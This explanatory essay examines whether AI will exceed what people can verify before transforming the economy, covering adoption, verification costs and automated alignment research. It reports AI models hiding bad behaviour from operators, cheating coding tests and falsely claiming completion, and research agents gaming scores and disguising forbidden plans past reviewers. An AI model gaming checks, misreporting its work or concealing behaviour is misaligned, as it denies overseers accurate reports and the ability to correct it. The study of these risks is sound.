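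If Yudkowsky is right, AI will reach the limit of what people can check before it transforms society. He expected an early system that partly understood its situation to avoid doing things its operators would detect as bad, and he thought the operators would take this as a sign that it was good. People would then misjudge the system while the economy looked normal. This depends on AI developing a motive to hide bad behavior, and people can't tell whether it will from how smoothly the economy grows.

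### When adoption takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect the economy to change slowly, but they don't expect a sudden end. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. AI companies can improve a model quickly, but organisations still have to change how they work.

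Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed people. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, the benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics.

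Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor described a tool meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. The developers had not noticed that this information gave away the answer in their tests. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to take their time.

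In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest would set the pace. Doctors didn't wait for hospitals to approve chatbots, and in one study 76% reported using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The AI Futures Project also argued that the most important early users would be AI companies, governments and armed forces, which could act long before the average firm.

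These figures show that individuals can adopt AI quickly, but not how much of the work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a treatment plan has missed anything is still doing most of the job. The reply is stronger on who adopts first, because a few AI companies and government offices can have large effects even if few people use AI heavily.

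Even if AI's abilities grow smoothly, slow adoption could mean that AI does work people cannot evaluate before it transforms society. Suppose that within five years AI companies routinely use AI for research that nobody can judge, but hospitals, schools and builders take 25 years to reorganise around it. AI would then be doing research that people cannot check 20 years before it transformed the rest of the economy.

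Caution can also delay the point at which AI must do work people can't evaluate, because a hospital that refuses such work doesn't reach that point. It comes before AI transforms society only if bold users accept such work while cautious users hold back change in the wider economy. The AI Futures Project expects something close to this, although it argued that AI would spread quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also gave a reason to doubt that checkable work is enough to transform society. They noted that it is easy to test whether an AI can sort legal requests by area of law, because each request has a correct answer. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but this work is harder to test because a filing has no single correct answer. If other professions are similar, AI could do all of their easily checked work while people still did most of the valuable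 work.

### How much could the savings add up to?

Economists have a simple way to estimate how much a technology raises productivity, which follows from a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain ≈ share of total cost × average cost saving

The share is the fraction of the economy's costs that goes to tasks the technology affects. If those tasks account for 20% of all costs and the technology makes them 30% cheaper, the gain is about 20% × 30% = 6%. An economy that spends $100 would save $6, which it could use to produce something else.

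Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that over ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI on tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy, at an average saving of about 14%. That gives a total gain of only 0.66%. He then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53%, because the early studies of AI covered tasks that are easy to learn. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, so he expected AI to help less with them.

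Acemoglu's estimates of the savings are dated, because they came from studies of early chatbots and agents can now do much longer tasks. But his last adjustment, for tasks without an objective measure of success, is still relevant because those are much the same tasks that people find hard to check.

The formula works best for small changes. It can underestimate the gains because it leaves out new products, faster research and the extra investment that a richer economy can afford, and because it assumes that people don't buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Erdil and Barnett think the extra investment could make growth perhaps ten times faster than today. The formula can also overestimate the gains, because it ignores the cost of reorganising a firm and any damage that doesn't show up in the measured saving.

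A related calculation shows how much work AI would have to take over to transform the economy. Suppose AI makes a share s of all work free, the workers it replaces move to the remaining jobs, and people still need the different kinds of work in the same proportions. Output then rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. It rises by a quarter if s is 20%, doubles if s is 50%, and grows tenfold only if s is 90%.

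Real economies are more flexible than this calculation assumes, since people would probably use more of whatever AI made cheap. But many of the replaced workers couldn't easily do the jobs that remained. The calculation suggests that automating a fifth of all work could cause great disruption without bringing change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Checkable work would have to include most of what people are paid to do for its automation to transform society on that scale.

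### What checking does to the savings

The cost of checking affects how much a firm saves by using AI. Suppose a person charges $100 for a job, and an AI does it for $5 but gets it wrong one time in ten. A reviewer always catches the error, and a person then redoes the job.

If the check costs $10, the average job costs $25: $5 for the AI, $10 for the check and $10 to cover redoing one job in ten in full. If the check costs $50, the average job costs $65, so the saving falls from 75% to 35%. If such jobs make up 20% of all costs, the gain in the productivity formula falls from 15% to 7%.

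Cheaper AI hardly changes this. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold each year. At that rate, the cost of the AI's part of the job would drop from $5 to about 38 cents in a year, but the total with the expensive check would only fall from $65 to about $60, nearly all of it for human time.

The firm could also skip the check, paying $5 a job and bearing the consequences of any errors. If a check costs $50 and the AI gets one job in ten wrong, skipping is cheaper whenever an error costs the firm less than $600. If the AI improves to one error in a hundred, the threshold rises to $5,100. A more reliable AI therefore makes it more tempting to stop checking, which may be sensible when errors would do little harm.

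Skipping the check is less sensible when other people bear the damage. Suppose each error does $3,000 of harm, of which the firm pays $300. If one job in ten contains an error, skipping the check saves the firm $60 a job and costs it an average of $30 in damage, so the firm gains $30. Everyone else loses an average of $270 a job. A rival that keeps checking has higher costs and may lose its customers.

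In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) developed an economic theory of this problem. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They expected the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify to widen. In their model, people's capacity to check AI's work limits how much real value it produces, however much output it generates.

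They divided work into four zones. The examples in the table are additions to their scheme.

| Zone | Cost to automate | Can people afford to verify it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Low | Yes | A program with thorough tests |
| Runaway Risk | Low | No | A long analysis of a proposed policy |
| Human Artisan | High | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit | High | No | Bringing up a child well |

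If most of the economy lies in the Safe Industrial Zone, AI can transform society mainly through work people can check. If a large share lies in the Runaway Risk Zone, automation would save a lot of money there, but the cost of checking would cancel much of the saving. Catalini and colleagues argued that firms will then find it profitable to use AI without checking its work. The result could be what they called a "Hollow Economy", where measured output rises quickly but much of it doesn't do what people wanted.

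They cited the early success of chatbots as support. People first adopted AI widely for conversation, pictures and short pieces of code, which users can often check within seconds. This fits the theory, but these were also the things early models did best.

The theory also predicts that checking will become scarcer. A firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer experts, a loss that Mitchell and colleagues also feared. Existing experts who turn their knowledge into training data help AI replace them. Catalini and colleagues warned against using AI to check other AI as a shortcut, because the two may share blind spots.

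The weakest assumption is that verification will stay expensive. Proof checkers have already made one kind of verification almost free, and scalable oversight might do the same for others. Work can therefore move from the Runaway Risk Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone. Catalini and co-authors accept that better tools and training could let checking keep pace, and they propose making firms pay for the harm their AI does. If the firm in the example had to pay the full $3,000 for each error, skipping the check would save it $60 a job but cost it an average of $300 in damage, so it would go back to checking.

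### The evidence from 2026

AI companies' revenue and user numbers have grown fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and The Business Times put it at more than $40 billion in August 2026. An Axios report in September put it at almost $70 billion, but relied on unnamed sources. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI says ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million that October.

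On the August figures, the two companies together earned roughly a thousandth of world output. If their revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in a little over six years, but it would be unreasonable to expect that many triplings in a row. Revenue is also a poor measure of AI's output, since many people use it for free and get more from it than they pay. Its small share and fast growth are therefore both weak evidence about whether a transformation will happen within a decade.

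Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. At half a percentage point a month, the share would take nearly ten years to reach 80%. Adoption may speed up, but a firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work, so deep changes could take even longer.

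Large firms are ahead of others in using AI agents. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. New technology often costs money before it raises profits, as electric motors did, so the unchanged share could reflect either a slow start or disappointing tools. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is already transforming business.

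The gap between activity and results can be seen more closely in software. According to a September MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but programmers at the top of that range produced only 30% more software releases, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Checking could explain part of this, because people must review and test code before releasing it, and that step may not have become much faster. But a shortage of reviewers wouldn't by itself explain the weak downloads. AI may also be adding code that matters little, or producing software that few people want. Measuring how long finished code waits for review could help separate these explanations.

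The clearest sign of a wider social effect is in the job market. In an August 2026 update to a Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Junior employees often do work that a senior colleague can check, so the gap is what we would expect if AI replaced checkable work first. It also fits the worry that firms are training fewer future experts. But the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and other changes could have affected the same occupations.

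Work that people can check is probably enough for AI to have large social effects. Young people's employment and the amount of software people write already show signs of change, and AI has proved hard mathematical theorems that a computer can verify. People can still judge the results in all of these cases. If the change in employment spreads to older workers or many more occupations, AI will have had a large social effect while people still do most of the work in the economy.

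Transformative impact is much harder to reach this way. It requires AI to take over most of the economy, much of which is physical work such as building, nursing and repair. People can usually tell whether a pipe still leaks, but firms would have to build and install capable robots to automate the repair. AI is advancing faster at analysis, planning and research, where good checks are often difficult or unavailable. The work that people can check most easily may therefore be some of the last that AI takes over, and AI could go beyond what people can evaluate in research or policy while people are still doing most repairs.

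## Whether AI research outruns human checking first

AI research may determine whether AI transforms society before it must do tasks people cannot evaluate. AI that is good at this research could help build better AI, which would make both happen sooner.

Some of this research is much easier to check than the rest. Developers can often see from a test score whether a change made a model more capable, but to make it safe they need to know how it will behave in situations that nobody can safely stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programs can score 80% of the work in a capability project but only 40% in a safety project, and people have to judge the remainder. If AI does the scored work ten times as fast and the work people judge takes as long as before, the capability project goes about 3.6 times as fast and the safety project only about 1.6 times as fast.

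A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, thought this difference might be impossible to remove. The commenter argued that a company can eventually judge its capability research by its revenue but can judge its alignment research only by fallible human opinion, and that it can recover from failed capability research and try again. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because bad evaluation slows capability research too. If an AI flatters a researcher by basing its plan for a better model on the researcher's mistaken ideas, the plan will fail, so companies have a commercial reason to fix such problems. Carlsmith accepts that the fixes might come too late for safety.

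### Doing safety research while people can still judge it

Leike's 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* listed automated alignment research as one of three parts of OpenAI's approach. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team, including Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. Episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023) summarised the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and using it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, but automated alignment research remains one of the leading proposals for aligning superintelligence.

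Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research on the grounds that a safe superintelligence could do this research itself. Building a safe AI researcher of human ability therefore can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, and is probably easier. Such a researcher would help people build a safe superintelligence sooner, and might make it possible if they couldn't have done it alone.

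The plan needs a period when AI is good enough to do the research but people can still judge the results. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, described such a period in 2024. AI could replace people in any remote job, but it would mostly succeed in ways that people could at least loosely follow. It would do much of the research on how to align far more capable systems, while human researchers tried to understand enough to know how well that research was going. Once those more capable systems arrived, events would move too fast for anyone to recover from a major mistake. Bowman expected the useful period to begin gradually but warned that it might end abruptly if AI sped up AI research enough.

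Suppose the remaining safety research would take ten years at today's pace. In the example above, people have to judge 60% of it, which still takes six years. If the useful period lasts one year, the plan fails even if the AI does its own part instantly and without mistakes.

Carlsmith suggests saving time by letting the AI continue while people check its earlier results and step in only when they find a problem. The AI would then be building on unchecked work, so a mistake found late could invalidate months of research.

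### Judging the work or judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to decide whether to trust a piece of work: examining the work itself (output-focused evaluation) and examining who or what produced it, and how (process-focused evaluation). Someone who knows no string theory can't check a textbook on it, but might reasonably trust one if they know that respected professors wrote it.

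Most real judgements combine the two, and the second can matter a lot. Suppose 90% of one researcher's papers are sound and only 50% of another's are. A reviewer who is equally careful with both passes every sound paper and catches half of the unsound ones. Among the papers that pass, about 95% of the first researcher's are sound, compared with about 67% of the second's.

We usually have good evidence that human colleagues are trying to do good research. Carlsmith thinks such evidence is harder to get for AI, so people need to examine its work more closely. Developers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or use interpretability tools to look at its internal workings. They could also train a model to imitate one trusted researcher so closely that they trust it to act like that person on new problems, though nobody knows whether there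 is enough data.

Process-focused evaluation becomes more important as the work gets harder to judge. But much of the evidence about a model comes from easier tasks, so Irving's objection to relying on generalisation applies here too. A model that was deliberately deceiving its developers could also behave well in their experiments, which would make the results misleading.

### Which research people judge well

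Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they look mainly at a measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users. Most experimental science needs more judgement, because people must decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. But an interpretation usually predicts further results, which other scientists can test. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such science, and that a lot of alignment research is of this kind.

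He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, where people have no experiment or formal proof to settle a question. They have to rely on argument, as in philosophy, and they often go on disagreeing. His examples from alignment include working out how AI might cause a disaster and building a safety case, an argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. A subject can leave this category when someone finds a way to test it. For example, the original proposals for debate and amplification were conceptual research, but researchers later tested some of those ideas in experiments.

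Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a human-level AI alignment researcher will mostly take experimental work. That AI could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight and interpretability, which would help people judge the remaining conceptual work. He acknowledges that deciding whether to trust this AI would itself depend partly on conceptual judgement, because somebody has to combine many different results into one estimate of the risk.

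The record of experimental science is also less reassuring when time is short. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 counted strongly against it, and Einstein's theory of relativity followed in 1905. Physicists corrected the mistake, but 18 years is far too long if people have only a year or two to judge AI's research.

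### Safety assessments with hidden errors

The Institute's paper describes AI agents and people working together on an overall safety assessment of each new model. The assessment estimates the probability that the model is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the company releases the model, which then helps assess its successor. The paper is about assessments that look convincing but are wrong. It does not cover sabotage by the AI or cases where researchers fail and know it.

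Human research contains errors too, but the paper gives four reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find.

- Training favours mistakes that reviewers miss, as in the earlier example of convincing errors.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't expect. An AI might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could alert the model under test, and a reviewer might never think to look at the name.
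- Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from enormous amounts of data.
- AI agents often share training data and may be copies of the same model, so they are more likely than human researchers to make the same mistakes.

The paper's introduction adds that AI could produce so much research that reviewers would have to hurry and would miss connections between results.

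The paper argues for these problems but doesn't measure how often such errors occur. It cites company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But evaluators caught that behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The argument about incomprehensible research concerns future systems, while the one about shared mistakes already applies whenever a developer uses several copies of one model to check each other.

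### Why more reviewers may not help

Suppose three reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, all three miss it 20% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose one flaw in ten is invisible to all of them, and each independently misses one in nine of the others. Each reviewer alone still misses 20% of flaws, but adding reviewers cannot bring the share they all miss below 10%.

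| Number of reviewers | Independent mistakes | One flaw in ten invisible to all | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | 20% |

A developer who tested only one reviewer at a time would get the same 20% in every case. To tell the cases apart, the developer would have to give several reviewers the same planted flaws and see whether they missed the same ones. Even this test would cover only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

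The same problem affects the evidence in a safety assessment. The Institute's paper gives the example of ten studies that each suggest a model is safe but share an assumption about how such models work. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each study's result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.002%. If their results all depend entirely on the shared assumption, the ten studies provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still 25%. The developer could therefore be far too confident that the model is safe, even if every study is right about its own experiment.

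According to the paper, debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine evidence that is connected like this. One of its suggestions is to have an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what researchers learned. Another AI, given only those studies, would try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its success would show how much the new studies had captured. People would have much less to read, but if the original studies shared a mistaken assumption, the new ones could preserve it.

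### Automated research on ten measurable failures

Two experiments published in the summer of 2026 tested AI on very different kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems in AI behavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, Chen as a fellow. For each problem, five agents read earlier research and proposed ways to train a small model to behave better. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents had up to 48 hours and could read each other's findings between attempts.

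The score came from three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score well. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

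For every problem, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They usually also did well in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI converses with the model to try to bring out bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't carry over in this way, so these broader improvements depended heavily on people choosing several good measures.

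For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. But the agents could learn from their results and try again, while each human idea got one attempt. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 scored methods, so it probably included some luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

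In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had found about 2,400 training examples that raised the model's audit score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's usual alignment training, scored 72%. This is an early example of a weaker model helping to align a stronger one. But Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit, so the comparison may overstate how well its version would behave in ordinary use.

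Chen and colleagues identified cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it used training data that imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 both approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so it may have missed tricks that it wouldn't recognise as cheating, and the true rate could be higher.

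### Two open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that no program could score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote them knew the questions well enough to judge the results in depth.

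Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. It did all the engineering, which included searching the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on technical errors. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

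The agents abandoned good ideas too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several methods, saw them fail in small tests, and wrote a paper claiming that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts and never accepted one in about 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to start again. This is some evidence that AI can recognise poor research more easily than produce good research. But both papers were poor, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

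Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. GPT-5.6 Sol found a better dataset than Claude had but otherwise failed in much the same ways, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The experiment still covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was close, which they disclosed as a possible bias. They published the reviews and most of the records so others could check their conclusions.

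### Comparing the two experiments

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known failure | Answer an open question |
| Feedback | A score after every attempt | AI reviews of drafts |
| Number of attempts | About 150 scored methods | One final paper per question |
| Time available | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Standard | Beat the untrained model and human proposals | Produce a paper good enough for a top conference |
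| Outcome | Improvement on all ten failures | Both papers rejected |

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both main experiments, so a better model doesn't explain the difference in results. The results fit Carlsmith's view that research with a clear measure of success will be easier for AI, but they don't prove it, because the tasks also differed in how many attempts the agents had and how high the standard was. Judges might have rejected many of Chen's methods too if they had held them to the standard of a top conference.

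A fairer test would give both groups the same question but only one of them a score to improve. Experts could grade all the results without knowing which group had produced each one. If the group without a score did much worse, that would be stronger evidence that checkability was the cause.

Neither experiment tested the Institute's main worry, a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. Chen and colleagues didn't ask their agents to decide whether a model was safe to release, and the flaws in Kirgis's papers were obvious to experts. Those papers were also evidence that human judges are still ahead of AI on open-ended research. The dangerous period would begin when AI could write seriously flawed papers that persuaded experts.

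Chen and colleagues expect this kind of alignment research to slow as the problems get harder. Their agents could try many ideas because each took half an hour to test. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for several days, and a developer might need many such runs to see one. Capability research may continue to get quicker feedback, which would widen the gap between it and alignment research.

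### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies say the feedback loop has begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. When it published the figures, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed.

Those ratings could be too generous. If the raters wrongly counted one in ten of the other tasks as led by Claude, a true share of 18% would appear as 26%. But the same error would have put February's figure at about 10% or more, so a constant bias can't explain most of the increase. The increase could still be misleading if the raters changed or if Claude became better at making its contribution look important. Outside experts could check by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

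OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This claim also relied on the company's own measurements, and people still directed the research. Help Net Security reported that on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed human intervention. If the agents succeed at about 35% of these tasks, as OpenAI estimates, they complete fewer than 18% of all of them without help.

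Kirgis and colleagues question two other company claims. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but that contribution doesn't appear in its 81-page report on the models. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success on open-ended coding sessions, but another language model judged whether those sessions succeeded. Both claims may be true, but outsiders can't easily confirm them.

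How much AI speeds up research depends on the kind of work it does as well as the amount. Kirgis and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which Cunningham and co-authors at the Elasticity Institute consider what would happen if AI sped up only a narrow set of research tasks. Cunningham's team also calls for more data on how AI's strengths and weaknesses compare with those of human researchers. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the research as a whole would go only a third faster. A runaway loop would require AI to take over most of the remaining work, including the open-ended questions that it handled badly in Kirgis's experiment. AI could still speed up progress considerably before then.

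### Could people check a decisive result?

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2022 about whether people could safely use the most important research an AI might produce. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that no AI output could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it. He argued that the effects of an output that powerful would pass through a huge and poorly understood world, so nobody could tell by inspecting it whether those effects would be good.

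Christiano replied the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. He also rejected the idea that everything depended on one decisive act, arguing that AI could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating risks convincingly.

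Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a single large plan that people can't try out first, such as releasing an organism into the wild, and weaker for research that people can divide up and test. Chen's agents produced training methods that other researchers can run on new models, and those researchers can see whether the scores improve without trusting the agents' explanations. These methods are far from decisive, but Christiano's reply doesn't depend on any single method being decisive.

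His reply has a weakness too, because even if people can check every contribution, someone still has to decide whether all of them together make the next model safe. The Institute expects connected errors to go unnoticed in that judgement, which may be much harder to check than any of the research it draws on. A company could therefore get years of good alignment research from AI and still not know whether to release the model being studied.
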